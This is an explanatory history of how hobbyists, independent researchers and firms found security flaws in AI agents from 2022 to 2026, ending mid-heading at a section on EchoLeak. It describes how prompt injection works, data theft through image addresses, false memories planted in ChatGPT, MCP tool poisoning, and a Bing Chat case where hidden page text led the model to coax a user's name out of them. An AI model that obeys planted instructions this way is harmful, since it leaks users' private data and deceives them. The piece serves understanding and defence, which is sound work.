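# How hobbyists, independent researchers and open-source users found security flaws in AI agents

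## Who looks for flaws in AI agents, and what they look for

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, it can cancel a hotel booking for its user if it has the right access. Strangers write much of what an agent reads, and a cleverly worded email or web page can sometimes steer what the agent does with its user's files and accounts. From 2022 onwards, people outside the AI companies were often the first to show such flaws in public. They included hobbyists, security engineers working in their own time, university groups and start-ups selling defences.

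### Why a model takes content for commands

Agents run in a loop. According to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, a program sends a prompt to a model, processes the output (often by calling a tool that the output names) and puts the result into the next prompt. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, for example, the model first outputs a request to fetch the messages. The program fetches them and sends their full text to the model together with the user's request.

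By that point everything, including the developer's standing instructions and whatever a stranger wrote, sits in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.

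In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the open-source developer Simon Willison (2022) named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run. Willison hoped for the same fix, a model that would take instructions and data through separate inputs, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. David C also thinks a complete fix may never come, and warns buyers about any product whose seller claims to stop prompt injection.

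Developers use tags to mark which parts of a prompt come from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give those sources different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from that activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they gave the models text that was written the way users write but tagged as tool output. In four models, the classifier mostly reported a user and gave tool output a probability below 20%. It would have reported tool output almost every time if the models had identified the source by the tag alone.

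The style of a text can affect an agent's behavior more than its label does. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Models do resist the plainest attempts. In a test of 100 attacks, which counted as successful only if the agent uploaded a secret file, ordinary injected commands worked 0 to 2% of the time, except on one small open model, where they worked 26% of the time. But a model may refuse a command only because the wording resembles attacks from its training, and an attacker can change the wording.

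*ASIDE* (2025) sets out a standard way to score the underlying weakness, a model's failure to separate instructions from data. Testers take 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data, and insert an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A good model carries out the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions but not when it appears in the data.

### The names of the flaws

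Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In the direct form, the attacker is the person using the application. For example, someone using a translation service might enter instructions for the model to do something other than translate.

An indirect prompt injection is an attack placed in material that the agent reads during its work, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) described this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and against code-completion tools. They wrote that people had previously assumed the user typed the attack. With indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need access to the product, only to something the product will read, and NIST points out that the person harmed is often the user. CAISI,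 the US government's AI testing centre, calls the same attack agent hijacking in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in the description of a tool that an agent is connected to. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which covered the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The model receives a tool's full description, but the user typically sees a simplified version and so can approve the tool without seeing the hidden instructions. Invariant Labs classed tool poisoning as a special case of indirect prompt injection.

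Many of these attacks are meant to exfiltrate data, which means moving private data from the user's systems to someone who should not have it. The ability to load an image from a web address can be enough, because the agent can put stolen text into the address, and whoever runs that website then has the text.

Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect injection, the attacker is someone else and the user is usually the one harmed. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explained that the confusion matters because developers who think prompt injection is only about chatbots producing embarrassing answers will decide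 that it is not their problem.

The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection took shape partly in public argument. Learn Prompting, a teaching site, recounts an exchange on X that began when Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with prompts, showed an injection made of invisible text. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter asked whether it counted as prompt injection. Willison replied by distinguishing the two terms, and Kai Greshake, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, drew a diagram. Usage still varies. NIST treats jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack, while Ye and colleagues count some of them as prompt injection if the text imitates a trusted source. Two statistics on "prompt injection" may therefore cover different kinds of events.

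### One message, three conditions

In the mail assistant example, the user asks for a summary of unread messages. In one of those messages, a stranger asks the assistant to find a certain private file and send its contents to an outside address. The program puts the message into the prompt. The model treats the stranger's text as a request and outputs a call to open the file, and the program opens it. The model then outputs a call to send the contents, and the program sends them. The user still gets a summary, perhaps a good one. Every step used access that the user had granted, so the stranger didn't need to guess a password or break into a server.

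In a June 2025 post, Willison described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send data out. Without access to private data, a hijacked agent has nothing worth stealing, and without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to get an instruction to the model. If the agent can't send anything out, the model may still follow the instruction and open a private file, but the attacker won't receive the contents.

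Some of the conditions are harder to remove than others. A mail assistant needs access to private mail and has to read what strangers send, so the remaining option is to block the ways data can leave. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown this kind of theft, and noted that the makers had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took. These fixes did not remove the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

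A company can do this only for a product whose parts it controls. MCP lets users combine tools from different sources, and encourages them to do so. One tool may read private files, another may fetch web pages, and a third may make outside requests, but no single maker has approved the combination. Willison had already warned in April 2025 that MCP tools could easily create this combination, and one of his later examples, GitHub's official MCP server, met all three conditions in a single tool.

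Blocking data theft does not make an agent safe in general. NIST records that an injected instruction can also make an agent give a false summary or waste time on a pointless task, and neither attack needs a way to send data out. Security researcher Ariel Fogel gave a similar warning at a 2026 conference, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Fogel cited a rule from Meta that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in any session that runs without human approval. He called the rule a helpful heuristic for limiting damage, but said research had already shown attacks that work with only two.

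### The people who look

An outside researcher is anyone who looks for flaws in a product without being employed or contracted by its maker to do it. Getting started with AI agents is unusually easy. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) observed that anyone who can construct a sentence in some human language is a potential vulnerability researcher. Hobbyists use an ordinary account, can't see the code or the model's internals, and do it for fun and perhaps some attention online.

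Independent researchers have much the same access but do the work steadily, so they need a source of income. Readers who sponsor Willison for $10 get a monthly digest. Others live on consulting or keep a day job.

Bounty hunters are outsiders who look for flaws through bug bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports within a stated scope. The scope also defines which systems they may attack. The bounty platform HackerOne (2026) counted $89.1 million in payouts between July 2025 and June 2026. Its 92,194 valid reports covered software of every kind and earned an average of a little under $1,000 each. AI is a small part of this. SecurityBrief US used HackerOne's figures from a year earlier to put bounties for AI-related flaws at just over $2.1 million. HackerOne (2025) also announced a 540% rise in prompt injection findings, though it sells these programmes and has good reason to publicise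 large increases. Companies' adoption of AI programmes grew by 270% in the same year, so some of the rise in findings must come from more people having permission to look.

Averages don't show how often a hunter earns nothing. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, reports results from the company's own public programme, which opened in 2017 and is not specific to AI. Sophos paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or about one in five, and the average payment was about $450.

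Users and maintainers of open-source software have a large advantage in finding flaws because they can read the code. According to ITPro's *Microsoft patched a critical vulnerability in its NLWeb AI search tool*, Aonan Guan and Lei Wang found a serious flaw by auditing the public repository of NLWeb, a Microsoft project that lets people query websites in ordinary language. The flaw, a long-familiar type of web bug, let outsiders read files on the server. Some of the flaws outsiders find in agents are, like this one, ordinary bugs in the software around the model. Users who report bugs in free projects rarely get paid. Their main reward is a program that works, and the maintainers who fix the bugs are often volunteers too.

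Academics are paid through salaries and grants, and they need publications. They can also run open models on their own machines and examine the models' internals, as Ye and colleagues did with their classifier. No one can do this through the chat window of a commercial product.

Start-ups that sell defences pay staff to find flaws, and a good finding also advertises their products. Invariant Labs ended its notice about tool poisoning by recommending its own security tools, among other measures. Ten days later, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for the same problem. The flaw was real, and Invariant published enough for others to check it, but its judgement of how much protection everyone needs deserves more suspicion.

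Few of the people involved fit only one of these descriptions. Guan, for example, fits several. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft AI web project NLWeb plagued by common security flaw* identifies him as a senior cloud security engineer at Wyze, a maker of smart-home devices, who did the NLWeb research independently. Two Johns Hopkins University researchers helped him with a set of findings on coding agents in 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists bounties of $100, $500 and $1,337 for them. Two of the three people behind the role-confusion paper give their affiliation as "Independent", and the third is at MIT. Greshake and colleagues came from a university, a research centre and a security company. The headline on Fogel's talk called him an "OWASP researcher", after the open software-security community he contributes to, but Poireault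 also gives his employer, the vendor Pillar Security.

Survey figures are consistent with this. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), based on more than 2,000 responses from people on the company's bounty platform, found that most part-time hackers have a job in a security-related field. Bugcrowd's summary gives the share as 81% and says that 92% of hackers are 34 or younger. The survey is not specific to AI agents, and it misses amateurs who post a screenshot of a flaw without joining the platform. Still, professionals working outside their jobs probably make many of the discoveries that appear to be amateur.

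### From private report to publication

Most of these people practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has had time to fix it. The delay avoids giving criminals a working attack while users are still exposed, and knowing the flaw will be published gives the maker a reason to hurry.

The person who finds a flaw first reports it privately, through a security address or a bounty platform, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it. The maker then decides whether the report is valid and how serious the flaw is. Security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. Many makers give the flaw a severity score, usually from 0 to 10, which rises with the ease of an attack and the damage it could do.

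The maker then has to fix the flaw. On HackerOne's platform, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, but the number of valid reports still open rose by 131% because reports arrived faster than companies could deal with them. If criminals are already using a flaw, a maker may release a temporary fix first. *Report a Security Vulnerability*, the policy of Guan's employer, Wyze, provides for this.

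After fixing the flaw, the maker publishes an advisory and the flaw receives a CVE, a public identifier that security scanners and administrators use to track it. Practice varies, and Wyze promises an advisory only for severe issues. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* listed the CVE number for a flaw that could leak data after one click on a link. It added that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers and that no one had reported real attacks. Finally, the finder publishes an account of how the flaw worked, so that others can check the claim and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

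Guan and Wang reported the NLWeb flaw on 28 May 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 1 July, according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s plan to fix the web with AI*. When Guan published on 6 August, Microsoft had still not issued a CVE, though the two had pressed for one. Microsoft said that customers using its repository were automatically protected. Guan disagreed, saying that anyone running a copy of NLWeb had to install the new version and that fewer of them would hear they needed to without a CVE.

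## 2022 to 2024: prompt injection is named in public and used to leak data

In May 2022, staff at Preamble, a small AI security firm in Pittsburgh, were testing GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were starting to build into their own products. They found that a command in the user's text could override the developer's instructions. In one test, the model had to label sentences true or false, and it gave the label specified by a command placed among the sentences. Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May and sent more examples the next day. OpenAI acknowledged the first email within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

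The firm kept its examples private for about four months. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, later explained in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* (2026) that it decided not to share the attack because it was so simple and effective. The firm called the attack "command injection" and applied for patents on defences. Its main idea was to mark each token as trusted or untrusted, which is close to the separate inputs that Willison later hoped for.

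McHugh argues that OpenAI made the attack possible in January 2022, when it released models trained to follow instructions. Earlier models only continued a text, so attackers had no instruction-following to exploit. This is a reasonable explanation of why such plain commands worked, though Preamble sells defences against prompt injection and benefits from being known as its discoverer. McHugh concedes that the flaw did little harm in 2022. The models had no tools, memory or internet access, so an attacker could get little more than unwanted text or a wrong label.

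### Goodside's examples and the Remoteli.io bot

Riley Goodside showed the same flaw in public on 11 September 2022, US time. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained a command to print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It still did so when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" the next day.

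His comparison with SQL injection wrongly implied that prompt injection could be fixed in the same way. A developer posting as Glyph pointed out on Twitter that SQL injection comes from a syntax mistake that a programmer can correct, but instructions to a language model have no formal syntax.

People proposed defences anyway, and others broke them. Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way past it. Several people wanted a second model to check for attacks. Marco Buono responded with an input that included an instruction for the checker to report that nothing was wrong. Niel Thiart noticed that OpenAI already had a model with separate inputs for instructions and text, but it also followed commands in the text. By 16 September Willison had concluded that a defence that worked 99% of the time would not be good enough, because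 someone would soon find an attack that got through. Developers would also have to retest their defences with every new version of the model.

On 15 September, Twitter users tried the attack on a bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to posts about remote work. The Decoder reported that users added new commands to their posts and got the bot to threaten people, draw pictures out of text characters and take the blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. One user got it to reveal its original instructions. Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

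Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) called prompt injection a real security exploit, but also "much funnier" than SQL injection. Willison told Ars Technica that the damage depended on who saw the output, and that if only the attacker saw it, the worst likely result was an embarrassing screenshot.

Preamble's private report gave OpenAI four months' notice without showing anyone else how to carry out the attack, but nobody knew how to fix the flaw, and it still worked in September. Developers who were pasting users' text into prompts most needed to know about it, and a private email to OpenAI did not reach them. Goodside's posts did, and people debating the flaw in public ruled out several bad defences within days. But the publicity harmed Remoteli.io, which learned about the flaw from the crowd exploiting it.

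Going public also affected who got credit for finding the flaw, which Willison named prompt injection. Ars Technica noted that Preamble had published an academic paper on it a few days before the bot episode, but Goodside's posts got far more attention. The Decoder wrote that Goodside noticed it first. Preamble released the record of its report on 22 September. The next day Jon Cefalu, who worked there, claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), citing the news coverage and the attacks on a real product as his reasons for speaking up. By December, Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credited Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the public release.

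### Commands in material the model retrieves

Over the following months, outsiders mostly used the technique to read the hidden instructions of AI products. The writer swyx recovered the prompts behind Notion's AI features in December 2022, according to posts collected by Willison. In February 2023, Kevin Liu got Microsoft's new Bing chat to print its confidential rules, including one against revealing its internal name, Sydney. These leaks embarrassed companies but exposed no customer's data. swyx argued that prompts were never really secret, since companies ship them as part of the product.

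In all of these cases, the attacker typed the attack. Greshake and colleagues published their paper on indirect prompt injection in February 2023. They had started work before any suitable product existed, so they built a mock assistant that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. They gave it only prepared material and no access to real systems.

An email in the mock system could make the assistant look through the user's contacts and forward the same email to them. If the contacts' assistants also read mail automatically, the instructions would spread like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved planted instructions to its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, and then it followed the planted instructions again.

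The researchers then tested a real product, Bing Chat. Its sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, so they hid instructions in pages stored on their own computers, where nobody else would come across them. On one page, they instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. In a test session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about the journalist's work, then whether they used a pen name, and finally urged them to follow a link that contained their name in disguised form. The model came up with this persuasion itself, from hidden instructions that stated only the goal.

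Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text got through when it came from a web page. Retrieval let strangers put text into someone else's conversation, and tools let that text trigger actions. Before then, it had seemed reasonable to watch what users typed, because a user who attacked a chatbot mostly affected their own conversation. Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code. Willison (2023), commenting on the Bing demonstration on 1 March, called letting chatbots consume text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

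The paper demonstrates attacks but gives no success rates, so it can't show how often they would have worked on ordinary users. Its attacks on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, worked in small examples but lost much of their effect in larger programs. But the researchers wrote that their prompts often worked on the first try, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks took.

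They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft, then published their prompts and code. They considered it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since everyone already knew that prompts could steer a model. OpenAI gave a similar reason for closing a report the following year.

### Images that carried data out

In the spring of 2023, two people independently found that a chatbot could leak data through image addresses even if it had no tools. ChatGPT and Bing Chat could include images in their answers, and the user's browser loaded them automatically from any site.

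The software engineer Roman Samoilenko found this in ChatGPT at the end of March. His *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described a website that secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied. When the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the answer included an invisible image whose address carried part of the conversation. He reported that the attack sometimes failed because the model's output varied, and that passwords were much harder to extract than ordinary messages. He recommended that OpenAI stop displaying such images. Willison (2023) shared the finding on 14 April.

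Johann Rehberger, a red-team instructor who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the same leak a few days after Samoilenko did. He reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April, and the two companies responded very differently.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem and started on a fix. On 15 June it told Rehberger that the fix was in place, he wrote in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, though in 2026 he gave the date as May. Bing Chat would now load images only from a few trusted addresses, and his earlier attacks stopped working. The change blocked this way of leaking data but did not stop text on a web page from steering the model.

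OpenAI did not yet have a bug bounty programme, so Rehberger corresponded with the company by email. He wrote in *ChatGPT Plugins* that he warned OpenAI that plugins would let attackers exploit the leak remotely, but the company called the image display a feature and planned no changes. His later post *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the company's decision as "won't fix". This is Rehberger's account, and OpenAI's reasoning is harder to know. The leak may have looked minor while users still had to paste the attack in themselves.

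That September he sent OpenAI a draft about more advanced versions of the leak and got only an automated response, according to *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. By then OpenAI had added plugins, and in November it let paying users build custom versions of ChatGPT. On 12 December Rehberger published an account of his own, called "The Thief". SecurityWeek reported that the chatbot offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked the player for an email address and password, and sent them to an outside server.

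OpenAI's first fix arrived about a week later, more than eight months after the report. ChatGPT's website now checked with an OpenAI server that an image address was safe before loading it. Willison (2023) welcomed the fix on 21 December but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from outside sites. Rehberger tested it the day it appeared, and in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* he called it a step in the right direction. Some outside addresses still passed the check for no clear reason, and he managed to leak the word "hi". The iPhone app didn't have the check. He warned that OpenAI would have to add it to every app separately, because each app had to request the check itself.

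### Plugins that acted without asking

A plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service such as a travel site or a mailbox. *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023) says OpenAI began releasing plugins and web browsing on 12 May 2023. Within days Rehberger reported that ChatGPT had followed instructions he had put in a video's transcript when a plugin fetched the transcript for a summary. Losey found this hard to believe and set out to test it.

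Rehberger next showed that a web page could make ChatGPT start a second plugin. A user asked for a summary of a page, and instructions on the page made ChatGPT then search for flights through Expedia. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes a reporter repeating this with a copy of one of the site's articles. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then searched for flights from Seattle to Hawaii without asking permission.

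An unwanted flight search is harmless, but some plugins could read email. On 19 May, Willison (2023) linked to a demonstration in which a web page opened through a browsing plugin made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through a plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services. ChatGPT then summarised the email and sent the summary out through the browsing plugin. Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of private data theft through plugins. With both plugins switched on, ChatGPT met all three conditions for data theft that he later set out.

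Zapier promptly began requiring users to confirm each action. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger stressed that the model must not be able to give this confirmation itself, since planted text could also tell ChatGPT to click a link in the chat. Zapier's fix protected only Zapier's users, so every other plugin maker would have to do the same unless OpenAI built a confirmation step into ChatGPT.

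OpenAI did publish a rule that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user, but Rehberger doubted that anyone was enforcing it. In *Plugin Vulnerabilities* he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act for them on another. He sampled a few and found more that web pages could hijack. One of them, Chat with Code, could make a user's private GitHub code public. Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no response. He also wrote to plugin makers, but some never replied and some contact pages no longer existed.

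Then, apparently by accident, ChatGPT posted something to GitHub by itself in a Reddit user's conversation while the Chat with Code plugin was switched on. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A few hours later, OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking the confirmation rule. Months of private messages had not achieved this. Rehberger reported the removal in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* and added that other plugins remained vulnerable.

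### False memories in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, so that it could recall facts about a user in later conversations. Greshake and colleagues had found a weakness in a mock version of this a year earlier, and in May 2024 Rehberger showed that the real one had the same weakness. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes how a shared document, an uploaded image or a web page could make ChatGPT store false facts about the user. The document and the image worked easily, but the web page was less reliable. Rehberger got ChatGPT to store dozens of false memories at once, and planted text could also delete everything it remembered. The user's only warning was a small "Memory updated" notice.

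The web page was harder because ChatGPT at first refused to store anything from it. This suggested that OpenAI had quietly added some protection to browsing. Rehberger got past the protection a few times and concluded that it depended on the model recognising an attack, not on a fixed rule in the software.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", not a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because an outsider could change data in a user's account and affect every later conversation. OpenAI's label makes some sense if a false memory only makes the model's answers worse, but less if the memory can contain an instruction.

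In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the false memories with the old image leak. ChatGPT's new Mac app had shipped without the image check, as he had warned in December. If a user of the app visited a malicious page, ChatGPT would store an instruction to send every later message and answer to the attacker, including those in new conversations.

OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September 2024, about 17 months after Rehberger first reported the image problem. In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he explained that the fix stopped the data from leaving, but a web page or document could still plant memories. He advised users to check their stored memories regularly. OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" in a statement quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*.

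### Bugs in the code and failures of the model

OpenAI's distinction between a safety issue and a security vulnerability is hard to apply because many attacks on agents involve both the model and the software around it. A useful test is whether a developer can remove the danger by changing the software, without making the model harder to fool. If so, the software itself had a flaw.

In February 2023 Ludwig Stumpp used prompt injection to read a well-known GPT-3 application's secret key for OpenAI's service. The application ran parts of the model's output as program code, so anyone who could steer the output could run their own code. Programmers have known for decades not to run text from untrusted sources as code, and passing the text through a model first did not make it safe.

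LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools, made the same pattern easy to copy. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) describes how a LangChain chatbot answered questions about a database. The model wrote a query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the results into an answer. A user who could get the model to write a different query could attack the database without writing any SQL. Another LangChain component did arithmetic by running Python code that the model wrote, and it received a CVE for this in April 2023. Developers can reduce the risk by confining such code or by giving the chatbot a database account that can only read certain tables, even if the model can still be fooled.

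These mistakes were common. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites a study that found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks for building AI applications. Twelve let an attacker run code on the server. The study also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, nearly all to the same kind of attack.

Auto-GPT, an open-source program that became popular in early 2023, gave a model a goal and let it write its own follow-up prompts, browse the web and run code. In mid-2023 the security firm Positive Security showed that a web page Auto-GPT had been asked to summarise could steer it into running an attacker's commands. Separate flaws in how the program confined the code it ran let those commands reach the rest of the user's computer. Auto-GPT's maintainers fixed those flaws, but they could not make the model ignore instructions in a web page.

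Projects like these rarely had money for bounties. In August 2023 the security company Protect AI took over huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software, and refocused it on AI and machine learning. Protect AI paid the rewards itself, so researchers could earn money by examining free libraries whose maintainers had no budget. Anyone could sign up and choose a project from a list. The platform probably favoured ordinary bugs, since a researcher can point to a faulty line of code more easily than to a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions.

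Some flaws in AI products did not involve the model. Salt Security found that a weakness in ChatGPT's login process could let an attacker install a malicious plugin on someone else's account. It also found flaws in individual plugins that could have let attackers take over GitHub accounts. Nobody disputed that these were vulnerabilities, and OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Plugin Vulnerabilities Exposed Data, Accounts* reports that the companies released patches.

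Published counts suggest that most of the flaws were ordinary bugs. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) covers 529 vulnerabilities reported in 77 projects used to build and run language models, and classifies 98 of them, fewer than one in five, as specific to language models. But such counts miss much of what Rehberger found, because a flaw that a company classifies as a model safety issue may never be recorded as a vulnerability. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates flaws that involve the model from other flaws in the surrounding software, and collects 116 cases across the two categories.

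For failures of the model there was still no standard repair, as Rehberger noted in *Trust No AI* (2024), an overview of his cases.

### What vendors treated as a bug by the end of 2024

The image leak combined a model failure with an application bug. The model followed a stranger's instructions, which no one could reliably prevent. The application then loaded an image from any address, which its maker could quickly change. Over 2023 and 2024, more and more companies agreed that they were responsible for fixing the application bug.

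Microsoft was early to fix the same leak in its Azure AI Playground, a site for trying out models. Rehberger reported it on 24 July 2023, and Microsoft had fixed it by 13 September, according to *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. He also found it in GitHub's Copilot Chat, where text in a code file could make the assistant leak other code. According to *GitHub Copilot Chat*, he reported it on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed on 6 March that the bug was valid and that it was already tracking it. By 16 June GitHub had fixed it by blocking images from untrusted sites, according to Willison (2024), who listed Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM as earlier products with the same flaw. That October, academics used a disguised prompt to pull personal details out of Mistral's chatbot, and Willison noted that Mistral had restricted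 images too, "as all chat interfaces should".

Blocking images did not stop every data leak. In August 2024 Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work email and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, a malicious email or shared document made Copilot search for other messages without the user's consent. Copilot then hid what it found in a link, using invisible characters, and clicking the link sent the data out. The stolen text could include one-time login codes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024). Microsoft also fixed this flaw.

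Most of these dates come from one researcher, who chose which products to test, so we can't tell from them how many companies had the flaw and never heard about it. Companies' attitudes still clearly changed, even at OpenAI, which had called the leak a feature in 2023 and was issuing fixes for it in 2024. Companies usually accepted only the route the data took as a bug, and still treated the model's tendency to follow instructions in planted text as a research problem.

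Even the routes for leaking data were hard to close for good. On 10 December 2024 the security company Tenable asked OpenAI where to report a way around its image check. OpenAI replied the same day and asked for the details, but had not deployed a fix when Tenable (2025) published the flaw.

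## 2025 and 2026: poisoned tools, hijacked browsers and coding agents

OpenAI did not need another company's help to fix the leak that Tenable reported, because it owned both ChatGPT and its image check. MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, made such fixes harder because an agent's tools could now come from several makers.

### Tools written by strangers

MCP connects clients to servers. A client is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A server is a program that offers tools, and anyone can write one and put it online. When a user connects a server, the client requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The client copies this into the prompt because the model has no other information about what the tools do or when to call them.

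Models are supposed to follow these descriptions. A calendar tool might come with a note to check the user's time zone first, and a useful agent will check it. But the model has no reliable way to tell such a note from a harmful one, which can affect the agent even if the model never calls the tool.

Invariant Labs, a start-up in Zurich, demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025 with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description also contained an instruction to read two private files and pass them as an extra input. One file held the user's credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was an SSH key, which gives its holder access to remote computers. Cursor's agent read both and sent them to the server with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded approval box hid the key.

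In a second test, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and to a malicious one. The malicious server's description included a made-up rule about the trusted email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. It didn't need to call the malicious tool, so a user who checked the log might see only calls to trusted tools.

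A server can change a tool's description after the user has read it and installed the tool. Invariant called this a rug pull and compared it to a known problem with PyPI, a public library of Python code, where a harmless package can turn harmful in a later version. Invariant recommended that clients show the full descriptions, refuse any that have changed since the user approved them, and put boundaries between servers. Refusing changed descriptions would stop a rug pull but not a tool that was malicious from the start, and showing full descriptions helps only users who read them.

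These attacks required the user to install a malicious server. Eight weeks later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack in which every tool was trustworthy. GitHub stores programmers' code in public or private repositories. Its official MCP server lets an agent work on everything in the user's account. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

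The researchers put instructions in an issue on a public test repository for a Pac-Man game. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the test user's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could see. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

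GitHub could not fix this alone. heise online pointed out in *Attack via GitHub MCP server* that the demonstration used no bug in GitHub's server. The server gave the agent only the access that came with the user's account. When GitHub receives a request for a private repository, it can't tell whether the user wanted it or a stranger's text prompted it. Invariant Labs proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that an agent may work with only one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also hinder anyone whose work spans two repositories.

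Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead, but they offered no figures. Invariant found the flaw with its own scanner and sold software that enforces rules like the one it proposed.

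### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

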